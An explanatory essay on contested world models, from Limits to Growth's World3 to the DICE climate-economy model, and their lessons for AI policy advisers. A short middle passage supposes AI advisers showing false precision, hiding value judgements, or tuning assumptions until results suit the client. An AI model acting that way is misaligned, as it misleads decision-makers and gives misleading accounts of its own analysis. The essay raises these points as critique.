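# Lessons from Contested World Models for AI Systems That Advise on Long-Horizon Policy

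## What world models are and why long-range policy relies on them

A world model is a computer representation of how a whole economy, society or planet changes over time. People use world models to estimate the effects of actions such as taxing carbon or halving the birth rate. Modellers have used them to advise governments since 1971, and two families have drawn most of the attention. One began with Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and includes the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of a collapse in population and industry within a century. The other consists of integrated assessment models (IAMs), which join the economy, energy use and the climate in one calculation. Both families remain in use despite heavy criticism. AI systems have begun to take over parts of the same work, and they may repeat the earlier models'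 failings.

### The basic terms, from a household budget

Suppose a couple wants to know how much they will have saved in thirty years. They earn $60,000 a year after tax, spend $50,000, and put the remaining $10,000 into an account that pays 3 per cent interest. A spreadsheet with a row for each year adds the interest and the new saving to the balance, and arrives at about $476,000. This spreadsheet is a model in the sense used by *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows et al., 1972), which defines a model as "an ordered set of assumptions about a complex system". A model in this sense need not run on a computer or cover the whole world. The balance is a stock, the saving is a flow that adds to it, and the interest creates a feedback, because a larger balance earns more interest. System dynamics, the method Forrester developed, represents whole societies with stocks, flows and feedbacks.

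A parameter, such as the interest rate, is a number the modeller fixes to set how strongly one part of a model affects another. If the couple raises the interest rate from 3 to 5 per cent, the final sum grows by about 40 per cent, to about $664,000. In a sensitivity analysis, modellers change inputs in this way to see how much the outputs change.

Calibration means choosing parameters so that a model's output matches chosen data. Suppose the couple's only record is a balance of $53,091 at the end of year five. Saving $10,000 a year at 3 per cent reproduces that figure, and saving $9,608 a year at 5 per cent comes within about a dollar of it. After thirty years, the two versions differ by roughly $163,000. Forrester did something similar on a larger scale. The model runs in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) start from estimates of conditions in 1900, and Forrester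 adjusted the model so that its curves passed through the conditions of 1970. Matching data in this way rules out some combinations of parameters but can leave more than one that fits.

A scenario is an output conditional on stated assumptions. For example, if both partners keep their jobs and the account pays 3 per cent, they will have $476,000. A forecast predicts what they will have without attaching those conditions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, insists on the difference. The preface to its *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

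In practice, scenarios and forecasts are hard to keep separate. Meadows and colleagues wrote that they wanted their model to show only broad patterns of behaviour, such as growth, oscillation or collapse, not exact predictions. Yet their first conclusion was that if present trends continued, "the most probable result will be a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline", which adds a forecaster's judgement of probability to a scenario. Users blur the distinction too. According to the Cambridge University Press chapter *Scenarios* (2022), researchers often took a single high-emission scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use all six.

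### Why horizons of decades are different

Weather forecasters improve because they learn the next day whether they were right, but someone who gives thirty-year advice at forty doesn't find out until seventy, after the power stations have been built. Early results may even be misleading. Forrester held that a policy that improves matters within five to ten years usually makes them worse after that. A familiar example is a household that saves money for several years by not repairing its roof, then has to pay for the damage. Forrester was generalising from models of companies and cities, however, so his claim can't count as independent support for such models.

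History also happens only once, so nobody can repeat the twentieth century with a lower birth rate, whereas the couple can compare itself with thousands of others. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming* (Nordhaus, 2017) notes that IAMs also lack the probabilistic structure that standard statistical tests need. Experts call it deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it.

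People also respond to the policies that affect them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people base their decisions on the policies they expect, so changing a policy changes the behaviour that modellers measured under the old one. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still give no useful guidance on what a different policy would do.

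Economists call this the Lucas critique. One of Lucas's examples is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. People who know the tax will soon end spend a larger share of their remaining income, so a model fitted to their earlier habits immediately underestimates their spending. Lucas was criticising the statistical models of the day, which did not include Forrester's, but the critique applies to other kinds of model too. The model in *The Limits to Growth* contains a curve linking income to the number of children that families want, and Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that the curve reflected past behaviour and that future policies might alter it. Lucas did allow that economists have some hope of estimating how people will respond if governments change policy by announcing rules that everyone understands.

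Even so, governments can't put off long-range decisions. A carbon price changes incentives in both energy and farming, which changes emissions and, through the carbon cycle, affects temperature decades later. Few people can work through such a chain in their heads. Climate scientists also need figures for future emissions to project warming, and IAMs now supply most of them. Officials may therefore be using numbers from these models without ever having heard of them.

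### From a flight home to AI-built simulations

The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials worried about the world's long-term problems, invited Forrester to its meeting in Bern on 29 and 30 June 1970. Forrester sketched a system dynamics model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home, according to Hayes (2012) in *Computation and the Human Predicament*. According to Hecox (1976) in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, a first version was running in early July, and the Club met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 20 July to study it. Forrester expanded it into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* in 1971.

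The Club meanwhile set up a one-year research programme at MIT under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows, with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation. The team extended World2 into World3, a model of about 150 equations, and presented *The Limits to Growth* at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972. Hayes puts the book's sales at 10 million copies.

Climate-economy models followed some twenty years later. The IPCC's first emission scenarios, which an expert group prepared for its 1990 report, came from early integrated assessment models (IAMs). *The 'DICE' Model*, which Nordhaus published in 1992, presents one of the best known. Its premise is that societies should adopt environmental policies only when the benefits, broadly construed, exceed the costs. That comparison requires a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into lost output, and a discount rate,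 which scales down future costs and benefits. The IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, refers to about thirty IAMs, most of them from Europe, the United States and Japan.

In the 2020s researchers began to build simulations in which machine learning supplies some of the behaviour. AI researchers also use "world model" in a different sense, to mean an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the results of an action before acting. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) combine the two senses in *Economic World Model*. Their system learns how households behave from survey data and places those households inside a conventional economic model with calibrated parameters. They would have preferred to learn the whole economy from data, but faced much the same obstacles as when Lucas wrote fifty years earlier: policy changes behaviour, effects take a long time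 to spread, and records that follow households, firms and markets through the same events are scarce.

### What an AI adviser might do

An AI system can contribute to this work by summarising the results of existing models, building or running a conventional model, or acting as the simulator itself. In each case, the assumptions become hard to see at a different point.

When a minister asks what published scenarios imply for coal, an AI system can summarise the reports, but neither of them has read the code behind the results. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) are hard to explain even among experts, and *Scenarios* adds that the limits modellers acknowledge in their original publications are often left out when the results are reported elsewhere. An AI summary is another stage at which those limits can be lost. Some tools explain the model as well as its results. Metcalf and Schoenberg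 (2026) describe a test of this in *BEAMS*, an open project for testing AI modelling tools. The tool receives a finished model and an analysis of which feedback loops drive it, and has to explain the model's behaviour. A correct answer restates known facts about the model without showing whether the model resembles the world.

When an AI system builds or runs a conventional model, anyone can read the equations, but the system may not state why it chose these variables and this range of policies, or how many earlier attempts it discarded. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) points out that people with no training in system dynamics can now use language models to draw causal maps, the diagrams of what influences what. In its tests, OpenAI's o1 model scored 100 per cent on causal translation, which means turning plain sentences about cause and effect into the structure of a model. Metcalf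 and Schoenberg run such tests with invented nouns, so that a tool cannot rely on what it already knows. They find that AI tools do worse at repairing quantitative errors and at causal reasoning, which means identifying the causes that experts consider essential in a real system. So the tools are better at writing down someone else's assumptions than at choosing their own, and an untrained user is ill-equipped to notice a poor choice.

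Other systems search for policies by running a model repeatedly. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) is a test environment built around GCAM, an established IAM, in which software proposes climate policies and receives a score for each. It counts failed attempts as well as completed ones and reports the parts of each score separately, which reveals some choices that are usually hidden. The agents in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) have more freedom. They propose investments, read the numerical results, revise the design and decide when to stop. The freedom to revise until the numbers look right is sensible in an engineering task with fixed physical checks, but it deserves more suspicion in policy advice.

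When an AI system serves as the simulator, it replaces the equations. *HouseholdBench* (2026) gives language models a household's past behaviour and circumstances and asks how it will respond to an event such as a stimulus cheque or the loss of a job. Most of the models beat a baseline that assumes no change, which is a modest bar. The link between the cheque and the household's spending lies somewhere in the learned weights, the numbers set inside the network during training, which nobody can read as equations. A critic therefore cannot dispute the shape of a particular curve, as a critic of World3 can, and has only the prediction to examine, perhaps with an explanation written by the same model.

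### Three failings, and the case for written models

Critics of world models repeatedly point to three failings, and an AI adviser could show any of them. False precision means stating a result more exactly than the knowledge behind it allows, as the couple would if they promised their children $475,754 based on a guessed interest rate. A hidden value assumption is a judgement about what matters, or whose welfare counts, that is built into a model as though it were a technical setting. Tuning to wanted outcomes means adjusting assumptions or methods, knowingly or not, until the result suits the modeller or the client.

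Defenders of formal models reply to all three objections that a leader who rejects the computer still uses a model. "The question is only a choice among alternative models," Forrester wrote. The model in a minister's head is incomplete and shifts within a single conversation, and colleagues around the same table rely on different models without noticing. When sceptics ask whether a model can be validated, the social scientist Joshua Epstein replies in *Why Model?* (2008), "Can you validate yours?" An unwritten model may be just as falsely precise, value-laden or skewed towards a wanted answer, but nobody can check it for these faults.

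Meadows and colleagues claim two advantages for written models: anyone can inspect the assumptions, and a computer can trace their consequences without error. The second claim is stronger. Forrester described building models to match one person's beliefs, refining each until that person agreed with every assumption, and then running it. Usually the system did not behave as the person had expected. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the household budget, since hardly anyone can compound interest over thirty years by intuition.

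Being able to inspect a model helps only if someone does it. When Hayes translated World3 line by line into a modern programming language, he found more than 400 constants and starting values, along with decisions that few readers of the book could have suspected. For instance, World3 multiplies the effects of food, health services, crowding and pollution on life expectancy rather than adding them, and the two methods can give dramatically different results. Hecox reports that early critics found the method uncomfortably close to its authors' preconceptions. Still, they could challenge the model in detail, as they could not have done with a minister's hunch, and a group at the University of Sussex produced a rebuttal longer than the book itself.

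The argument shows that a written model is easier to correct than an unwritten one, but not that its numbers are right, and Forrester conceded that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. Metcalf and Schoenberg conclude from the argument that AI tools should build explicit simulation models whenever they advise on social problems, because people cannot responsibly act on reasoning they can't examine. By that standard, a language model that predicts a society's response directly from its weights is more like the minister's intuition than like World3. One advantage it has over the minister is that analysts can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one assumption each time, and see how much the answer changes.

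## How the Limits to Growth model was built

Anyone can inspect World3, because the MIT team printed the whole program in *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, a technical volume published in 1974, two years after *The Limits to Growth*. Until then, critics had to work mainly from World2, Forrester's smaller model. World2 tracks five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital devoted to farming, natural resources and pollution. *New truths begin as heresies* (Lane, 2019) reprints its diagram, which also includes a quality-of-life score. World3 has the same general design but more than twice as many stocks.

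### Stocks, flows and lookup tables

World3 has five sectors. The population sector has a stock of people for each of four age groups. Births add to the youngest group, people move up as they age, and deaths reduce every group. The capital sector holds factories and machines, which grow through investment and shrink through depreciation. The agriculture sector has a stock of arable land. Farmers add to it by clearing new land, while erosion and building take land away. The stock of non-renewable resources can only fall. Pollution builds up as industry and farming release it, and declines as the environment absorbs it.

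Every figure in the model is a world total or average. Hayes points out that coal, iron and diamonds all count as the same abstract "resource units". A single pollution variable covers everything from pesticides to reactor waste. Meadows and colleagues accepted this coarseness to keep the model simple enough for people to understand.

The program moves each stock forward in time with a level equation ("level" is Forrester's word for a stock):

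new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Meadows and colleagues give the example of 10,000 people who have no children and of whom 5 per cent die each year. With a time step of one year, the new population is 10,000 + 1 × (0 − 500), or 9,500. The following year only 475 people die, which leaves 9,025. A rate equation gives the number of deaths, here 5 per cent of the population. The stock (the population) and the rate (deaths per year) therefore depend on each other. To handle this, the program calculates the rates from the current stocks, uses those rates to update the stocks, and repeats the two steps from 1900 to 2100.

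Hayes counted 12 level equations and 21 rate equations among the roughly 150 equations in World3. The rest are auxiliary equations, which calculate what the rates depend on, such as how much health care each person receives. Modellers have little freedom in writing level equations. For example, the world's population can change only through births and deaths. Auxiliary equations can take almost any form, and Hayes found most of the model's complexity in them, along with many of its roughly 400 constants.

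Many of those constants belong to table functions, which are lists of paired values. The program treats the pairs as points on a graph and fills in the values between them. One table function relates a country's wealth to its use of resources. In 1970 industrial output averaged about $230 per person worldwide and about $1,600 in the United States. Americans also used about seven times as many resources per person as the world average. Meadows and colleagues drew an S-shaped curve through these two points, assuming that other countries would follow the American pattern as they grew richer. They supported the shape with figures for steel use in different countries and for American use of steel and copper since the nineteenth century.

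The modelers had much less evidence about how pollution affects lifespan. They sketched several possible curves, tried each in the model, and found that the choice made little difference to the overall pattern. They then kept a cautious guess, in which a tenfold rise in pollution has almost no effect and a hundredfold rise has a large one. They argued that leaving the effect out would have been a worse error than guessing its size, which is reasonable because leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero.

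### From service capital to life expectancy

Service capital means houses, schools, hospitals, banks and their equipment. An increase in service capital should help people live longer, but World3 needs about a dozen steps to get from one to the other. The main ones are these:

1. Service capital determines the output of services, and dividing by the population gives services per person.
2. A table of nine values converts services per person into health services per person.
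3. A 20-year delay spreads out the effect, since new hospitals do not lengthen lives at once.
4. Another table converts the delayed figure into a multiplier for life expectancy. The program uses one table for the years before 1940 and a different one afterwards.
5. The program combines this multiplier with those for food, crowding and pollution to get life expectancy.
6. Life expectancy sets the death rate in each of the four age groups, and so the number of deaths.

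The switch in 1940 presumably stands for the arrival of modern medicine. It causes a sudden jump in the life expectancy curve that no real population experienced. The chain also forms a loop, because as the population grows, more people have to share the same hospitals.

In the fifth step, World3 multiplies the four effects. Suppose life expectancy is 60 years, and food and health services both fall to half their normal level. Multiplying the two halves gives a quarter of 60, or 15 years. If food and health had each contributed 30 of the 60 years and the program added them, the result would be 30 years. Multiplication therefore turns several moderate problems into a catastrophe much sooner than addition would. A complete loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero, so the modellers limited it to between 20 and 80 years.

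Hayes doesn't argue that multiplication is wrong. A starving population without doctors may well fare worse than adding the two effects would suggest. A more detailed program would contain more choices of this kind. For example, vaccination mostly helps the young and nursing homes mostly help the old, so a modeller could give each age group its own health table. It isn't obvious that this would improve the model, or where to stop adding detail.

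### Overshoot and collapse

Meadows and colleagues assumed in their "standard run" that there would be no great change in people's values or in the way the world had worked since 1900. In the model, population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly matching the actual population. About 95 per cent of the original resources are still in the ground in 1970. Growing industry uses up the rest ever faster, and each further tonne takes more capital to extract. Money that would have built factories goes into mines instead, until investment no longer covers depreciation. Industry then shrinks, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising until hunger and poor medical care push up the death rate. All this happens before the middle of the twenty-first century.

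Delays explain why growth goes too far. In *On Growth*, a book of interviews, Oltmans (1974) records Forrester's illustration of a feedback loop. A person filling a glass watches the water rise and turns off the tap when the glass is full. If the person saw the water level five seconds late, the glass would overflow. World3 contains many such delays. Parents take a generation or two to adjust family size to higher incomes, and today's children will have children of their own even if every couple decides to have fewer.

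Pollution has delays too. Meadows and colleagues describe a separate model of the pesticide DDT, in which the world begins to cut its use in 1970 and stops in 2000. DDT in fish keeps rising for 11 years after the cuts begin and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995. A government that waits for visible harm before acting will therefore see the harm get worse for years after it acts.

A delay alone doesn't cause a collapse. If a population grows past what its land can support, it may fall back and then fluctuate around that limit. A collapse lasts only if the overshoot lowers the limit itself. Deer without predators, for example, can graze a range so heavily that the soil erodes and the land feeds fewer deer than before. In the standard run, industry lowers its own limit by using up nonrenewable resources.

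Meadows and colleagues then doubled the initial stock of resources, in case they had underestimated it. Industry grew larger than in the standard run and released pollution faster than the environment could absorb it. The death rate jumped, food production fell, and resources were still badly depleted by the end. In a further run, they added recycling that, from 1975, cut the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level, and pollution again ended the growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world ran short of farmland and then of food.

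*The Limits to Growth* concluded that removing one limit only lets growth continue until it reaches the next. But in the model, the improvements that remove limits happen only once, in 1975. Industry keeps growing by a few per cent a year, so it eventually outgrows any single improvement.

### How long a fixed stock lasts

A formula that Meadows and colleagues put under their table of 19 minerals and fuels shows how much this matters. Let s be the number of years that a stock would last at today's rate of use, and let r be the yearly growth in use. The stock then lasts

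t = ln(r·s + 1) / r

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from adding up everything that people use. Over t years of steady growth, they use (e^(rt) − 1)/r times today's yearly amount, and the stock runs out when this total reaches s.

Take a stock that would last 100 years at present use:

| Assumption | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| Use stays constant | 100 |
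| Use grows 4% a year | about 40 |
| Use grows 4% a year, stock twice as large | about 55 |
| Use grows 4% a year, stock five times as large | about 76 |
| Use falls once to a quarter, then grows 4% a year | about 71 |
| Output grows 4% a year, use per unit of output falls 3% a year | about 70 |
| Output grows 4% a year, use per unit of output falls 4% a year | about 100 |
| Output grows 4% a year, use per unit of output falls 5% a year | never |

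Doubling the stock adds only 15 years, and even a fivefold increase doesn't restore the original 100 years. In the last case, use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, and total use never exceeds the stock. So the conclusion depends much less on how much ore there is than on whether people keep learning to use less of it per unit of output, as fast as output grows.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that most of the important resources would be extremely costly within 100 years, however optimistic one was about new discoveries, technology, substitution or recycling. They added the condition "as long as the demand for resources continues to grow exponentially". Their conclusion depends almost entirely on this condition. Technology, substitution and recycling are the main ways in which demand for newly mined resources might stop growing, so anyone who accepts the condition has already assumed that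 they fail to stop that growth.

World3 doesn't apply this formula directly, but its resource curve has a similar effect. Americans had about seven times the world's average industrial output and used about seven times the average amount of resources, so a world as rich as the United States in 1970 would use the same amount of resources per dollar of industrial output as before. The curve rises steeply at middle incomes and is nearly flat by the American level. Meadows and colleagues changed the curve for the recycling run, but in the standard run resource use per person at a given income never falls.

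The formula also gives a rough date for the collapse. World3 starts in 1970 with enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, they last about 60 years, until 2030, and doubling the initial resources adds about 16 years. This gives some support to the complaint, which Hayes reports, that nobody needs an elaborate computer model to show that exponential growth must end. The model does add an account of how growth might end, with population still rising while industry is already in decline.

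### Patterns of behaviour or predictions

The team's standard defence is that World3 shows only broad patterns, or "behaviour modes". Meadows and colleagues compared this with throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where it will land requires measuring the throw and the wind. They left the vertical scales off their graphs so that nobody would read exact values from them, and wrote that the exact timing of events was not meaningful.

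The conclusions of *The Limits to Growth* are bolder than this. The book calls a sudden decline "the most probable result" and, after presenting the standard run, states that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The second claim assumes no major change in the present system, so it is a conditional forecast, but still a confident one.

Lane, who works in system dynamics, insists that the two studies did not forecast, but concedes that people easily mistake such insights for forecasts, however clear the disclaimers. Nordhaus read them as forecasts, telling Oltmans in an interview that the MIT team predicted a lower standard of living by 2050, and either a pollution catastrophe or general starvation by 2070. Hayes isn't persuaded by the disclaimers, because Forrester and the *Limits* team offered their models as a guide to public policy.

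The defence seems right about dates and quantities. It would be unfair to count World3 as refuted if population peaked ten years later than in one of its graphs. But the model also predicts whether growth will end in levelling off or collapse, and that prediction can be wrong. People know a ball will fall because they have seen many balls fall, but nobody has seen an industrial world reach its limits.

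For this reason, much depends on the team's claim that the structure of the feedback loops matters much more than the numbers in them. According to Meadows and colleagues, even fairly large changes in the data may shift the date of a collapse but don't usually lead to a different outcome. Robert Boyd, the Sussex group and others who ran the models with randomly varied inputs (Monte Carlo runs) later tested that claim.

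Few of the critics denied that physical growth must stop at some point on a finite planet, which follows almost from arithmetic. The conclusion that it will end in collapse rather than a gradual slowdown depends on assumptions about the delays, the fixed stock of resources, and how people respond to scarcity. Nordhaus concentrated on the last of these.

### Nordhaus's critique and Forrester's reply

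Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" in the *Economic Journal* in 1973, some twenty years before his own climate-economy model. He criticized World2 rather than World3, whose details weren't yet generally available. Forrester, Low and Mass responded formally in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Nordhaus and Forrester also argued their case to Oltmans, in much blunter language than economists and engineers usually use in journals. Nordhaus called the assumptions pure fantasy, and Forrester replied that every one of Nordhaus's points rested on a gross error or a misreading.

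Nordhaus first objected that in World2, population grows faster as people become richer, so that in the long run everyone lives on the edge of starvation. Almost every empirical study had found the opposite. When he built a simplified version of the model in which population stayed level or declined slightly, people became richer than ever before. Forrester answered that Nordhaus had mistaken a function for its derivative and had compared the model's variables with statistics that measured something else. Forrester said he had corrected these errors and found that Nordhaus's own data supported World2. Such mistakes are easy to make because a curve in the model isolates one influence on births, while a country's birth rate reflects income, food, medicine and much else.

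The objection has much less force against World3, whoever was right about World2, although Nordhaus thought it probably applied there too. Meadows and colleagues plotted birth rates against national income per person, found that they fall as income rises, and built this relationship into the model. Population still overshoots in the standard run, partly because families take so long to adjust.

Nordhaus had the stronger argument on technology. He objected that World2 included no technological progress. He cited studies by the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, who had found that the output from a given amount of labour, capital, land and resources had risen by between 1.5 and 3 per cent a year for a century. At those rates, the same inputs would produce roughly 4 to 19 times as much after 100 years.

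Forrester was surprised by this reading and pointed to a sentence in *World Dynamics* that counts education and scientific research as part of capital. He argued that knowledge resembles capital because it helps to produce more of itself and decays unless each generation relearns it. He hadn't forgotten technology, then, but his reply doesn't answer Nordhaus, because more capital in these models means more output and therefore faster use of resources. Treating technology as capital leaves out inventions that let a factory make the same product with half the metal. World3 has no general variable for technology either. Meadows and colleagues preferred to represent each new technology separately, as in the runs with recycling and pollution control.

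Nordhaus admitted that nobody could say how fast technology had to advance to keep the system going, and that some new technology, such as fertilisers, had caused environmental damage. The exhaustion formula suggests that use of a single resource per unit of output has to fall roughly as fast as output grows. The productivity figures Nordhaus quoted don't show that this was happening, because they measure output against all inputs together.

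The dispute over prices is harder to settle. Nordhaus said that when a resource runs short in World2, its price doesn't rise, firms don't economise or recycle, people carry on like lemmings, and no political system intervenes. He thought that prices would work well for coal, ores and oil, which somebody owns, but not for clean air and water, which require government action. Forrester replied that a price cannot put more metal into the earth's crust and only determines who gets what remains. He said his model already included the real cost of scarcity, because poorer ores take more capital and labour to extract. He also quoted Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, who doubted that markets would anticipate distant shortages in time. Forrester expected that adding prices and finance to the model would make it less stable.

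Both men had a point, and the *Limits* team's own work helps show why. William Behrens, one of the book's four authors, built a separate model of a metal like chromium that included rising costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. Meadows and colleagues report that the metal would last about 400 years at constant use, and 95 years if use grew at 2.6 per cent a year. In Behrens's model it lasts 125 years, by which time other materials have taken over 60 per cent of its original uses. Doubling the reserves extends this to only 145 years.

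So prices delay the end of mining but don't prevent it. But gradually replacing one metal with another is very different from a collapse. World3 cannot show this kind of transition because it combines all resources into one stock, which leaves nothing to switch to. In World3's defense, substitutes may also run out if each one is another scarce metal, but this argument is much less convincing for abundant materials, such as the nuclear fusion fuels Nordhaus mentioned.

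Nordhaus's title also accused *World Dynamics* of "measurement without data". He told Oltmans that the book did not refer to a single scientific study, and that until somebody tested the model, it might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars. Forrester, by contrast, thought the most important material for a model was what people had observed about how others behave under pressure, and that most of this knowledge had never appeared in a statistical table. Four decades later, Hayes still found the *Limits* team casual about gathering data and hostile to statistical methods. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) also concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was.

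World3 drew on published data, and its curves generally agree with what the team knew of the years from 1900 to 1970. But this agreement is very weak evidence for the collapse. By 1970 the model's resource stock had fallen by only 5 per cent, so the historical record contained hardly any trace of the depletion that later makes industry decline. A model with no limits might have matched those seventy years just as well.

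Nordhaus wanted to work with much smaller models. He and the economist James Tobin had studied population, resources and growth with models of one or two equations, fitted to American data. He said that with 43 nonlinear relationships, as in Forrester's model, "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built". Forrester thought that traditional economics left people badly prepared for systems with many feedback loops. Lane saw the same weakness in Nordhaus's later work on the subject (Nordhaus 1992), and wrote that Nordhaus still seemed to have trouble with stocks, flows and change over time.

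## How climate-economy models are built and where values enter

DICE, Nordhaus's own climate-economy model, is close to the small, understandable kind he favoured. Its equations fill a few pages, and a fast desktop computer from 2021 can run it over 500 years under eleven scenarios in 12 seconds. It is less well grounded in data, which was his other standard. This is partly because nobody has data on a world 4°C warmer, and because some of the model's most influential numbers are moral judgements that data cannot settle.

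### Two families of model

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) fall into two families. Cost-benefit models put a money value on the harm from warming and compare it with the cost of cutting emissions. The main ones are DICE, FUND (by Richard Tol and David Anthoff) and PAGE (by Chris Hope). *Integrated assessment of climate change* (Weyant, 2014) cites a count of 27 studies from 1980 to 2012 that made independent estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nineteen used one of these three models, and most of the others simplified or extended one.

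Process-based models, such as REMIND, MESSAGE and GCAM, represent power stations, fuels, vehicles and land use in detail. Their users usually start with a climate goal, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and look for a cheap way to reach it. They don't need to estimate what warming costs, because the goal already sets how much warming to accept. Choosing the goal is also a value judgement, but governments make it openly at climate summits, whereas the judgements in a cost-benefit model are scattered through its equations.

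The two families overlap. DICE takes its costs of cutting emissions from process-based models. Modellers can also run DICE with a fixed temperature target to find the cheapest way to meet it, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does.

### One cycle of DICE

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes one product, and it runs in five-year steps. The equations below come from the latest version, DICE-2023, as first presented in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023).

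The cycle starts with output:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here K is capital, L is population and A is productivity. Barrage and Nordhaus fix the paths of population and productivity in advance, so in DICE population levels off at 10.8 billion and technology keeps improving however hot the world gets. In World3, by contrast, hunger and pollution can kill people.

In 2020 each $1,000 of output releases 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide from industry, so an output of $130 trillion releases about 38 billion tonnes. Emissions per dollar of output fall by 1.5 per cent a year at first, even without a climate policy. A policy then prevents some share, μ, of the remaining emissions.

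Land and oceans absorb a smaller share of carbon emissions as those emissions accumulate. In detailed carbon-cycle models, about 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the atmosphere after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. DICE-2023 approximates this effect, though Barrage and Nordhaus concede that it does so poorly for very large pulses.

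The carbon in the air traps heat. Doubling it adds 3.93 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the surface by 3°C. Roughly 1.7°C of this warming arrives with a lag of about four years, and the other 1.3°C with a lag of more than two centuries.

Warming then reduces output, and so does the cost of cutting emissions:

- share of output lost to warming = 0.003467 × T²
- share spent on cutting emissions = 0.109 × μ^2.6 (in 2020)

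T is the rise in temperature since 1765. Preventing all emissions in 2020 would cost 10.9 per cent of output, but preventing half would cost only 1.8 per cent, because the cheapest cuts come first. The cost of preventing all emissions falls to 2.7 per cent of output by 2100 as technology improves.

People consume part of what is left and invest the rest, which becomes capital in the next step. DICE converts each person's consumption into well-being, adds this up over everyone alive, and discounts the total for each period. World3 calculates forward from 1900, but the software that solves DICE searches across all years at once for the path of saving and emission cuts with the highest discounted total. This amounts to assuming a planner who controls the whole world and knows the future. The published version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024)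 puts warming in 2100 at 2.6°C on this best path and 3.6°C under current policies. It calls the assumption that every country takes part "highly optimistic".

### Where the damage figure comes from

At 3°C the damage function gives a loss of 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1 per cent of output. At 6°C it gives 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5 per cent. If output would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, output in a world 6°C hotter would be only about seven years behind where it would have been without warming. Many climate scientists would find that hard to believe, because the warming that ended the last ice age was of comparable size.

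Barrage and Nordhaus built the figure for 3°C from three parts. A survey of published studies gave 1.62 per cent, although most of those studies leave out extreme weather, biodiversity loss and social unrest. A study of tipping points, which are abrupt shifts in parts of the climate system, added 1 per cent. The last 0.5 per cent is a "judgmental adjustment" for everything else. They put what they call a warning label on the equation because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C of warming and have very little evidence beyond that. Their scenarios stay within this range for the first hundred years, but the model runs for 500 years.

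Some of the older estimates behind such surveys rest on weak reasoning. Keen (2021), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, traces one assumption to a 1991 paper by Nordhaus, which classed 87 per cent of American output as negligibly affected by climate change. The unaffected activities included finance, government, manufacturing and mining, supposedly because they take place in controlled environments. A chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report moved mining to the exposed group but otherwise repeated the reasoning.

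Other economists compared hot places with cool ones and assumed that warming would have the same effect over time. To show how little this reveals, Keen fitted a curve to the incomes and temperatures of American states. Income fell with the square of a state's temperature difference from the national average, with a coefficient of 0.318 per cent, and the correlation was weak. DICE-2023 has a similar coefficient, 0.347 per cent, derived differently. But a comparison between states can't show what happens when all of them heat up together, because Florida today can buy grain from cooler states. Keen concludes that Nordhaus, who had accused Forrester of "measurement without data", made up numbers to support a belief he already held. The evidence shows that the data were poor and the assumptions convenient, which are serious faults, but it doesn't establish Nordhaus's motives.

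Newer research avoids some of these mistakes. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes studies that follow the same countries through hot and cool years, and others that add up damage piece by piece, for instance by combining hurricane tracks with records of coastal property. These methods are better at isolating the effect of heat, but they still reveal little about a hotter century, because people adapt to lasting changes in ways they don't adapt to one hot summer.

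Economists also disagree about how warming harms the economy. In DICE, warming directly reduces output each year, but it may instead slow growth, as Pindyck (2013) argues in *Climate Change Policy*. If it cut growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, output after a century would be 9 per cent lower, and the gap would keep widening.

### The cost of one more tonne

The social cost of carbon is the present monetary value of all the harm caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, modellers run a model once as a reference, then again with extra emissions in a single year. The extra emissions make later years slightly warmer and people slightly poorer. Modellers discount each year's loss to the present, add up the losses, and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

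Suppose emitting an extra billion tonnes costs the world $2 billion in each of the next hundred years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, these losses have a present value of about $63 billion, so the social cost of carbon is $63 per tonne. DICE doesn't need a second run with the extra emissions, because the software calculates how a small change in emissions would affect welfare.

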